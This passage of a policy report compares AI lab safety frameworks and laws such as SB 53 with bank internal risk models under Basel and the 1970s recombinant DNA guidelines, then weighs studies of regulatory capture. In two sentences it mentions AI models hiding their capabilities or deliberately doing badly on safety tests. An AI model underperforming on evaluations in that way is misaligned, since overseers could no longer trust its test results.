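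Banks understated risk most for companies with very low estimated risk, where a small cut in the estimate saves a lot of capital. Within that group, an unsecured €100 loan needed €1.90 of capital based on the banks' estimates but would have needed about €6.10 based on actual default rates. Banks with less capital also gave lower risk estimates than better-capitalized banks did for the same company. In total, Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76 percent.

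The study found no sign that banks lowered their risk estimates for existing loans once a model won approval, a change supervisors would have noticed. The bias was stronger in loans made after the reform. Loan officers have some discretion over soft information, such as the quality of a company's managers, and leaving out unfavorable details would produce this pattern without any change to the approved model.

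Behn and colleagues do not accuse the banks of fraud. They also consider a more innocent explanation, that a bank tends to win new business from companies its model happens to rate too favorably. This probably explains some of the gap, but it fits poorly with the higher interest rates.

Behn and colleagues point out that the results do not show that banks had captured their supervisors either, because naive supervisors would have produced the same figures. Supervisors had to check hundreds of models one at a time and could not see the interest rates. Later evidence makes favoritism more plausible. In *Supranational Supervision*, Haselmann, Singla and Vig (2022) found that banks had to hold more capital for loans to the same companies when supervision moved from national authorities to the European level, and that the national supervisors had been more lenient with larger banks.

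The reform helped the big banks commercially. Those that adopted internal models increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to those that did not. Smaller banks could not spread the fixed cost of a modelling department over enough loans to make it worthwhile.

### Were the models better than the old rules?

The argument for internal models, as GlobalCapital's *Market Risk Capital* puts it, is that they measure an individual bank's risk more accurately than a supervisor's broad rule. The German data partly support this. Approved models were better at identifying which borrowers would default than models still awaiting approval, and banks shifted their lending toward companies they rated as safe, as the reform intended.

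So the models ranked borrowers well but set the overall level of risk too low. The ranking matters most to a bank deciding whom to lend to, but the level matters more to a regulator who wants the banking system to survive a crisis. The old rule ranked companies very poorly, but no bank could lower its 8 percent capital requirement. Behn and colleagues do not judge whether the reform was worthwhile overall, since the extra lending may have benefited some borrowers.

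### Limits on the models

The Basel Committee took a similar view in *Finalising Basel III* (2017), which states that internal models should measure risk more accurately than supervisors' formulas, but that banks have incentives to use them to minimise their risk weights. The committee kept the models for some risks but set minimum values for the estimates. It withdrew the advanced version for loans to banks and large companies, and ended the use of models for shareholdings and for operational risks such as fines.

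It also introduced an output floor. A bank's risk-weighted assets under its own models can no longer be less than 72.5 percent of the standard formula's result. If the formula gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At 8 percent, its capital requirement rises from €4.8 billion to €5.8 billion, still well below the €8 billion required under the formula alone.

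The floor was due to start at 50 percent in January 2022 and reach 72.5 percent in January 2027, but some countries are far behind. Britain plans to start applying the package in January 2027 and the part on market-risk models a year later, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel III* (2025). American regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal in March 2026 and issued new ones, according to the R Street Institute's *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update* (2026). The new version had no deadline, as Bautzer and Wilkes noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (2026). Behn and colleagues mention significant resistance from bank lobby groups. The committee moved from its 1993 formula to the models in less than three years, so discretion has been much slower to take back than it was to grant.

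### How far the banking case applies to AI

The main resemblance is the incentive. A lab that tests its models against its own thresholds under SB 53 also saves money and time if it finds the models safe, and Karnofsky described this pressure at Anthropic. The German study suggests that such pressure can bias results without anyone deciding to cheat, and that the bias would show up in judgment calls rather than in the written method.

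Bank supervisors had stronger tools than any AI regulator has now. They approved models before use, set the 99 percent confidence level and the multiplier themselves, and could compare the models' estimates with outcomes. Under the EU code, each lab sets its own safety margin. Bank supervisors also had more staff. The European Central Bank's review of internal models, which began in 2017, involved more than 200 on-site examinations and about 100 people, compared with about 40 people in the AI Office's safety unit.

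Researchers could check the German banks' risk estimates because thousands of borrowers default every year. Nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes, and a lab that underestimates the risk may never see a result that proves it wrong. The Basel Committee concluded in 2017 that even some kinds of loans default too rarely to model reliably.

Money also works differently. Internal models were optional and saved large banks capital, whereas a safety framework costs a lab money.

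### Biologists pause their own experiments

By the early 1970s, scientists could cut DNA from different organisms, join the pieces and put the result, called recombinant DNA, into bacteria that copied it. They mostly used *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut, and some scientists feared that an altered strain could escape and spread disease.

In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore and nine other scientists, several of them leaders in recombinant DNA research, published a letter in *Science* titled *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked researchers everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. The scientists acknowledged that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated"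 and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee.

In February 1975 researchers met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They voted to let most of the work proceed under precautions that matched the estimated risk. The table summarizes the levels of precaution in the conference statement, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975).

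| Risk | When it applies | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Scientists can assess the hazard accurately and expect very little | Ordinary practice in a clinical laboratory |
| Low | A new organism that should be no more harmful than the original | Restricted access, and safety cabinets for work that creates airborne droplets |
| Moderate | A real chance of creating something harmful | Gloves, lower air pressure to keep germs in, and weakened bacteria |
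| High | Potentially severe harm | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treated air and waste, and rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

Some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs, were to be postponed because no available precaution was good enough. Weakened bacteria were themselves a safeguard. Time's *Doomsday* described strains of *E. coli* so disabled that they would die almost at once outside the laboratory.

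### Rules that worked through grants

On June 23, 1976, NIH issued detailed guidelines based on these principles, with four levels of physical containment. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, insisted on guidelines rather than regulations because scientists would accept them more readily and NIH could revise them more easily, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. The guidelines carried no legal penalties, but a scientist who ignored them could lose NIH funding. Losing that funding was probably a more serious threat to a university laboratory that depended on grants than a $1 million fine is to a large AI company.

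NIH's grants gave it no power over private companies. Fredrickson explains in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that in late 1978 Health Secretary Joseph Califano asked agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers to extend the guidelines to private research.

Fredrickson released the guidelines only sixteen months after the Asilomar conference. He did so before finishing an environmental review because the voluntary agreements made there "were losing their hold on the scientists".

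### Why NIH relaxed the rules

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who drafted them had consulted too few infection experts, who knew that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. By April 1977 several of the originators had decided that they had greatly overstated the danger, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. Experiments under the guidelines had caused no known harm.

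But NIH had not included a procedure for changing the rules, and the revision took until January 1979. The new version exempted many experiments, lowered the containment level for others, and returned much of the responsibility to universities. It also allowed the rules to lapse once nobody needed them. The Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that after ten years of experience, many people believed the early estimates of risk had been exaggerated.

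The feared epidemic did not come even after NIH relaxed the precautions. That is stronger evidence than a clean record under the precautions, which might themselves have prevented an accident.

This case doesn't fit the theory that people who write their own rules make them too lenient. These scientists made their rules too strict, and the missing advice would have loosened them.

### Why Congress passed no law

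Members of Congress introduced twelve bills to regulate genetic engineering research. Most of the 1977 proposals would have made the NIH guidelines binding on everyone, turning the scientists' own standards into law. Supporters disagreed about enforcement and local rules. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted to let cities and states set stricter ones, while the House bill had a strong clause overriding them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

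Those being regulated also helped with the drafting. The Crimson reported that a House committee chairman asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill, though the committee later adopted a different one. An earlier, modest bill from Fredrickson's staff was meant mainly to override local rules for a limited time, much like the three-year preemption in the June 2026 draft from Obernolte and Trahan.

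Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter bills. Reason magazine reported that 137 delegates to a 1977 research conference signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill. Interest in a statute faded along with fear of the research.

### Who was in the room

*Germ line gene editing* recounts Kennedy's complaint that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy and "making it in private". The conference report by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues largely supports this. The organizers chose who came and proposed that nobody copy or distribute the recordings. But they admitted 21 journalists among the 155 participants, so the meeting was closed to the public but not secret.

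Erwin Chargaff, a prominent biochemist, objected that NIH would regulate research it also funded. Fredrickson opened the process somewhat by holding a public hearing in February 1976, which many scientists resented. In 1978 Califano added more members from outside science to the advisory committee. Fredrickson had doubts at first but later supported the change because it eased the political conflict.

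The best test of whether public involvement would have changed the rules comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard and MIT paused their riskier experiments while a board of residents studied the question. The board mostly agreed with the experts' rules, and in February 1977 the city let the work resume under standards that Time called only slightly stricter than NIH's.

### How far the biology case applies to AI

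The genetic engineering guidelines look more like an AI lab's safety framework than the bank rules do. The guidelines and the framework both sort hazards that nobody has yet observed into levels, attach precautions to each level, and hold back work that no precaution makes safe. Anthropic has said that it modelled its AI Safety Levels loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories.

The genetic engineering rules differ greatly from the AI labs' frameworks, though. NIH decided which experiments belonged at which level, whereas the labs set their own thresholds. NIH also funded most of the competing researchers, so one set of rules covered them and nobody gained much by ignoring it. No single funder has that kind of influence over the AI labs, and Anthropic gave competition as its reason for dropping its implied commitment to pause.

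Biologists learned that their bacteria were safer than they had feared, whereas Anthropic has become less able to show that its models are safe. Biologists could also test whether a weakened strain died outside the laboratory, but AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is hiding what it can do.

NIH loosened its genetic engineering rules only after publishing the proposed changes, holding hearings and answering objections from people who opposed the research. Under SB 53, a lab that loosens its framework must only publish the change and explain why it made it.

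## Expertise or regulatory capture: the arguments and the studies

Industry authorship alone does not show that a rule is bad. Banks that supplied their own risk estimates made them too low, but biologists who wrote their own safety rules made them too strict. People who want AI law to build on the labs' practices and people who call this regulatory capture mostly agree that the labs have influence. They disagree about how much lawmakers could learn from other sources and what the public loses by relying on the labs.

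### Why lawmakers would copy the labs

A legislator who wants to stop models from helping people make pathogens needs someone who knows whether a test can detect that ability, how long the test takes, and how to tell if a model is deliberately doing badly on it. Most of the people who know work at labs. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls the government's side of this problem a "technical deficit". Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins, and Jack Clark works for Anthropic.

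They also describe a "democratic deficit". If industry writes the technical standards, private organizations make choices about values that voters should be able to influence. Europe's standards bodies, for example, make such choices when they define acceptable risk. SB 53 leaves them to the labs.

Governments could acquire the knowledge themselves, but they struggle to match private salaries. A policy brief from Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, lists alternatives, each with a drawback. Borrowing staff can raise concerns about people moving back and forth between companies and regulators. Supervised trials of new products can favor the firms that take part, and the value of an advisory council depends on who sits on it.

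Cost is another reason for lawmakers to copy industry practice. A lab that already runs a test has the staff and software for it, so a law requiring the test costs that lab little. Lawmakers also know that the rule is workable, though not whether the test is good enough.

The argument about competition is stronger. If one lab spends three months testing each model and its rival spends a week, the careful lab releases later and loses customers. A law requiring both to test for three months removes that disadvantage. Anthropic made this kind of argument for SB 53, but the argument works only if the law sets the amount of testing. SB 53 does not, so the rival can write a framework that promises a week of testing.

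A former congressional staffer gave Wei, Ezell and colleagues a less kind account of the same incentive in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). Large companies may want their existing practices written into law, the staffer said, because they avoid new spending while competitors have to catch up. Both accounts can be true of the same company and the same law, so the motive matters less than whether the practice is worth requiring of everyone.

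Finally, company practice can change faster than a statute. Ball estimated in 2025 that training methods were becoming about 400 percent more efficient each year, which would cut the cost of an expensive ability to a tenth within about twelve months. Many legal thresholds also did not cover the first reasoning models, which gained much of their ability from further training after the main run. Dickinson adds that US agencies find formal rulemaking so slow and legally risky that they increasingly rely on informal guidance, which makes it harder for the public to hold them to account.

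But labs can use the same flexibility to loosen their rules, as Anthropic did when it dropped its implied promise to pause.

### Private regulators

Ball's proposal is meant to keep the speed of private governance without letting each lab judge itself. A government would authorize and oversee several private bodies, and a lab could choose one to check whether the lab met a heightened standard of care. In return, the lab would be protected from tort suits (civil claims for damages) over what customers did with its models.

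Suppose a criminal uses a model to write software that shuts down a hospital, and the hospital sues the lab. A certified lab would be protected, but an uncertified one would have to defend itself in court. The threat of such suits gives labs a reason to accept outside checks, without a legislature having to specify those checks in advance.

The proposal has several advantages over a law like SB 53. An outside body would judge the lab's conduct, so a vague framework would not be enough to earn protection. The check would cover the whole company, including its internal processes and the models it keeps for its own use, so a new kind of model would not fall outside it. Several bodies could try different methods at once, so a bad method would not bind everybody. Ball also thinks a third party could help labs share safety information that antitrust law might stop them from exchanging directly.

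This hurts the hospital, which loses someone to sue. Labs that do not fear lawsuits also have little reason to join, and they may be the ones that most need checking. Ball accepts that governance can provide only "a modicum of order" and that society may need a different system once advanced AI is established.

Hadfield and Clark would make the arrangement compulsory. Governments would set the outcomes, license private regulators and audit their results, and companies would have to buy regulatory services from a licensed regulator. They published a first version of the proposal in December 2019, almost four years before any lab had a safety framework. Their proposal is stricter than Anthropic's draft bill, which would not require evaluators to have a license.

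Their approach suits harms a government can count, and their examples include fraudulent bank transactions and self-driving car accidents. A regulator with a high accident rate would lose its license. Nobody can rank regulators by the number of AI catastrophes they prevent, so for the risks in the labs' frameworks, governments would have to judge the regulators' methods instead, which requires much of the expertise the system was meant to supply.

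Labs might also choose the most lenient regulator. *Both eyes open* (2023) models the incentives in markets for private regulators and argues that many private regulators with overlapping duties would resist capture better than a single public one. But the model does not include capture, and the paper warns that the rewards for being first to market could outweigh any incentive a government offers. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, compare today's paid evaluators to credit rating agencies, which had reason to rate bonds favorably because the banks selling them paid the fees.

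### The case against, and the best replies

Critics say that laws based on company practice require only what companies already do. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed worried about weak rules or none, rather than excessive ones. Yew and Judge explain how this can happen without obvious lobbying. Labs present their tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, but say the science is too new when a legislature proposes binding rules. Anthropic made this argument about SB 1047 in 2024, and OpenAI made a similar one to the US government in 2023.

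A test can be good enough to inform a decision and still be too crude for a legal pass mark. But a company that says it is too early to set one should also say what evidence would justify it, because otherwise the company could make the same argument indefinitely. Even a law that only copies current practice extends that practice to companies that were doing less.

The focus on catastrophe draws criticism from opposite political sides. An AI ethics researcher told Wei and colleagues that attention to text and image generators lets policing, military and surveillance uses escape scrutiny. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, applies the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory, named after two groups that supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales for different reasons. It compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists, who gave a moral purpose to rules that others could profit from.

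The best reply is that existing laws cover many of the other harms. The EU AI Act has separate rules for hiring and policing, and Dickinson argues that ordinary law on fraud and injury applies to AI without any new statute. SB 53 does not weaken those protections. But the labs' choice of risks can affect how legislators spend their limited time. The question is difficult partly because people disagree about what AI regulation is for. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named fourteen goals, and only harm prevention came up in most interviews.

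Laws that let firms interpret their own promises are harder to defend. A court can rule on a disputed sentence, as it would in a contract, but only after a prosecutor notices the problem and decides it is worth a lawsuit. Audits help, and so would a duty for auditors to report vague wording. The argument therefore supports better drafting more than abandoning frameworks.

The traditional worry about capture, that compliance costs keep out smaller rivals, has the least support here. Only three of Wei and colleagues' interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition. An economist among them said that barriers to entry were beside the point "when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". American state laws also reserve their heaviest duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. The worry is more plausible in Europe, where the main threshold is compute,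 and it will become more so if training costs fall and the threshold doesn't change. The German banking reform is a cautionary example because it favored the biggest banks.

A weak law can also block a stronger one. New York's governor used California's text to replace a stricter bill, which is good evidence for this objection. But Illinois legislators took the same text and added an audit, which is evidence against it. California's law left both states free to go further, whereas a federal law with broad preemption would stop them. Preemption is therefore a much better reason to oppose a weak bill than its weakness.

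### What the studies measured

Researchers have studied industry influence on AI policy with interviews, news reports, company documents and public comments. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) has the largest count of reported tactics. The table also includes Love's study of federal rules in general.

| | Material | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 17 interviews | Which channels of influence experts think matter |
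| Birhane and colleagues | 100 news articles | Reported tactics and the arguments used to justify them |
| Yew and Judge | Company statements and legal texts | No counts; selected cases of technology used to influence law |
| Tran and colleagues | 2,664 public comments | Evidence that commenters cite |
| Love | 854 federal rules on all subjects | Whether the binding text changed |

Wei and colleagues interviewed the experts in January and February 2024. Most worked at American universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staffers. None worked for a company developing general-purpose models at the time. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

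Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10 and control of information in 9. A think tank executive said that announcements such as Anthropic's scaling policy "essentially" set the agenda for regulation. Wei and colleagues add that this is not always harmful.

Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI. They gave their opinions before any American state had passed a law on frontier AI. The sample was small and not random, and the list probably prompted some answers, but the interviews still help show where to look for capture. Only one expert mentioned companies overloading officials with information, although this is Wagner's main concern about agencies.

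Birhane and colleagues sorted the tactics they found in 100 articles into 27 mechanisms in five categories. Of the articles, 25 came from a collection gathered by experts, and 75 were Reuters stories published around three AI summits between late 2023 and early 2025. Two researchers read each article separately and then agreed on labels. The articles contained 249 instances of these mechanisms, and only 11 articles had none. The most common justification, in 16 percent of articles, was that regulation stifles innovation. Self-regulation, the argument closest to the labs' frameworks, was among the less common.

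The count of 249 includes many instances that have nothing to do with writing new laws. One of the most frequent mechanisms was ignoring existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright, and hyping technology also counts as a mechanism. The results depended heavily on which articles were studied. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the experts' collection but in only 3 percent of the Reuters stories.

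The categories were also hard to apply. Before discussion, the two readers chose identical mechanisms for only 21 articles and had none in common for 35. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. The study is most useful as a catalog of tactics, and it cannot show that any of them changed a law.

Tran and colleagues tested a narrower idea, that companies win by supplying regulators with more technical evidence than anyone else. They used AI models to extract citations from comments on 40 federal requests for views about AI. Comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations contained 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as business comments of the same length. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

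This counts against the simplest version of information capture, at least in public comments. But a lab can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything, and officials may give such claims more weight than many cited papers. The sample also leaves out comments under two pages, most of which came from individuals. Tran and colleagues could not measure whether the evidence changed a rule, since many of the requests had not led to one.

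Their review of earlier research on federal rules in other fields found mixed results. Yackee and colleagues found that well-funded commenters, especially businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules, while large computer analyses found at best weak links between commenters' requests and the final rules. Love's finding that most cited comments changed nothing fits better with the computer analyses.

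Yew and Judge come closer to the law itself. In 2021 Google asked the EU to exclude open-source software from the AI Act, and the final Act has an open-source exemption, though it does not cover high-risk uses. This does not show that Google caused the exemption or that the exemption harms the public. Yew and Judge's concern about definitions is more persuasive. Meta called its Llama models open-source, though critics disputed the label, and a company that can stretch the term may escape duties meant to apply to it.

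Dickinson also cites Metcalf (2025) for the view that AI regulation is especially prone to capture, which is an argument about what is likely rather than a measurement of what has happened. Measuring influence on legislation would require systematically comparing successive drafts of a law with dated requests. None of these works on AI does this, and neither does Oleart and Flores Moléon's study of EU texts.

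### Tests for particular provisions

Regulatory capture is easier to judge one provision at a time, using facts that outsiders can observe. Asking whether a whole law is captured rarely gives a clear answer, because most of these laws contain some provisions the companies wanted and others they fought.

OpenAI and Anthropic both publicly supported the Illinois bill, which included an annual audit, one of the most costly duties for companies. Their support is some evidence of good faith, though weaker for Anthropic, which had already promised a similar review. In California, trade groups objected to the audit requirements that lawmakers later deleted.

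Of the provisions tested here, SB 53's rule on stolen model weights looks most like regulatory capture. A change that lightens a company's duties should have a safety reason, and this rule fails that test because labs need not report a theft until somebody dies or is hurt. The EU code's stricter rule suggests that earlier reporting is workable. CalChamber had asked for a narrower definition of safety incidents, though this does not prove that it wanted this particular clause.

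Expert claims should also be open to checking. The EU code's exception for labs that cannot find outside evaluators meets this standard fairly well, because the AI Office can examine the search, including any public call and the reasons for rejecting those who answered. Requiring labs to publish the results of the search would make the exception safer still. By contrast, CalChamber's argument that nobody understands the technology better than its developers gives outsiders nothing to check.

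If rules must adapt, as companies argue, they should be able to tighten as well as loosen. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would let an official raise the compute threshold, which would loosen the rule, but not lower it. A clause based only on technical knowledge would allow both. Nobody has shown who asked for this one, so the source of this bias in the text is unknown.

It also matters whether critics could answer a request before lawmakers acted on it. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support AI regulation in public but much less in private. For example, the EU AI Act exempts systems that only assist human decisions, and OpenAI had argued along similar lines in a 2022 white paper that stayed private until 2023. The argument may have been sound, but neither the people such systems assess nor independent researchers could reply to the paper when the company sent it.
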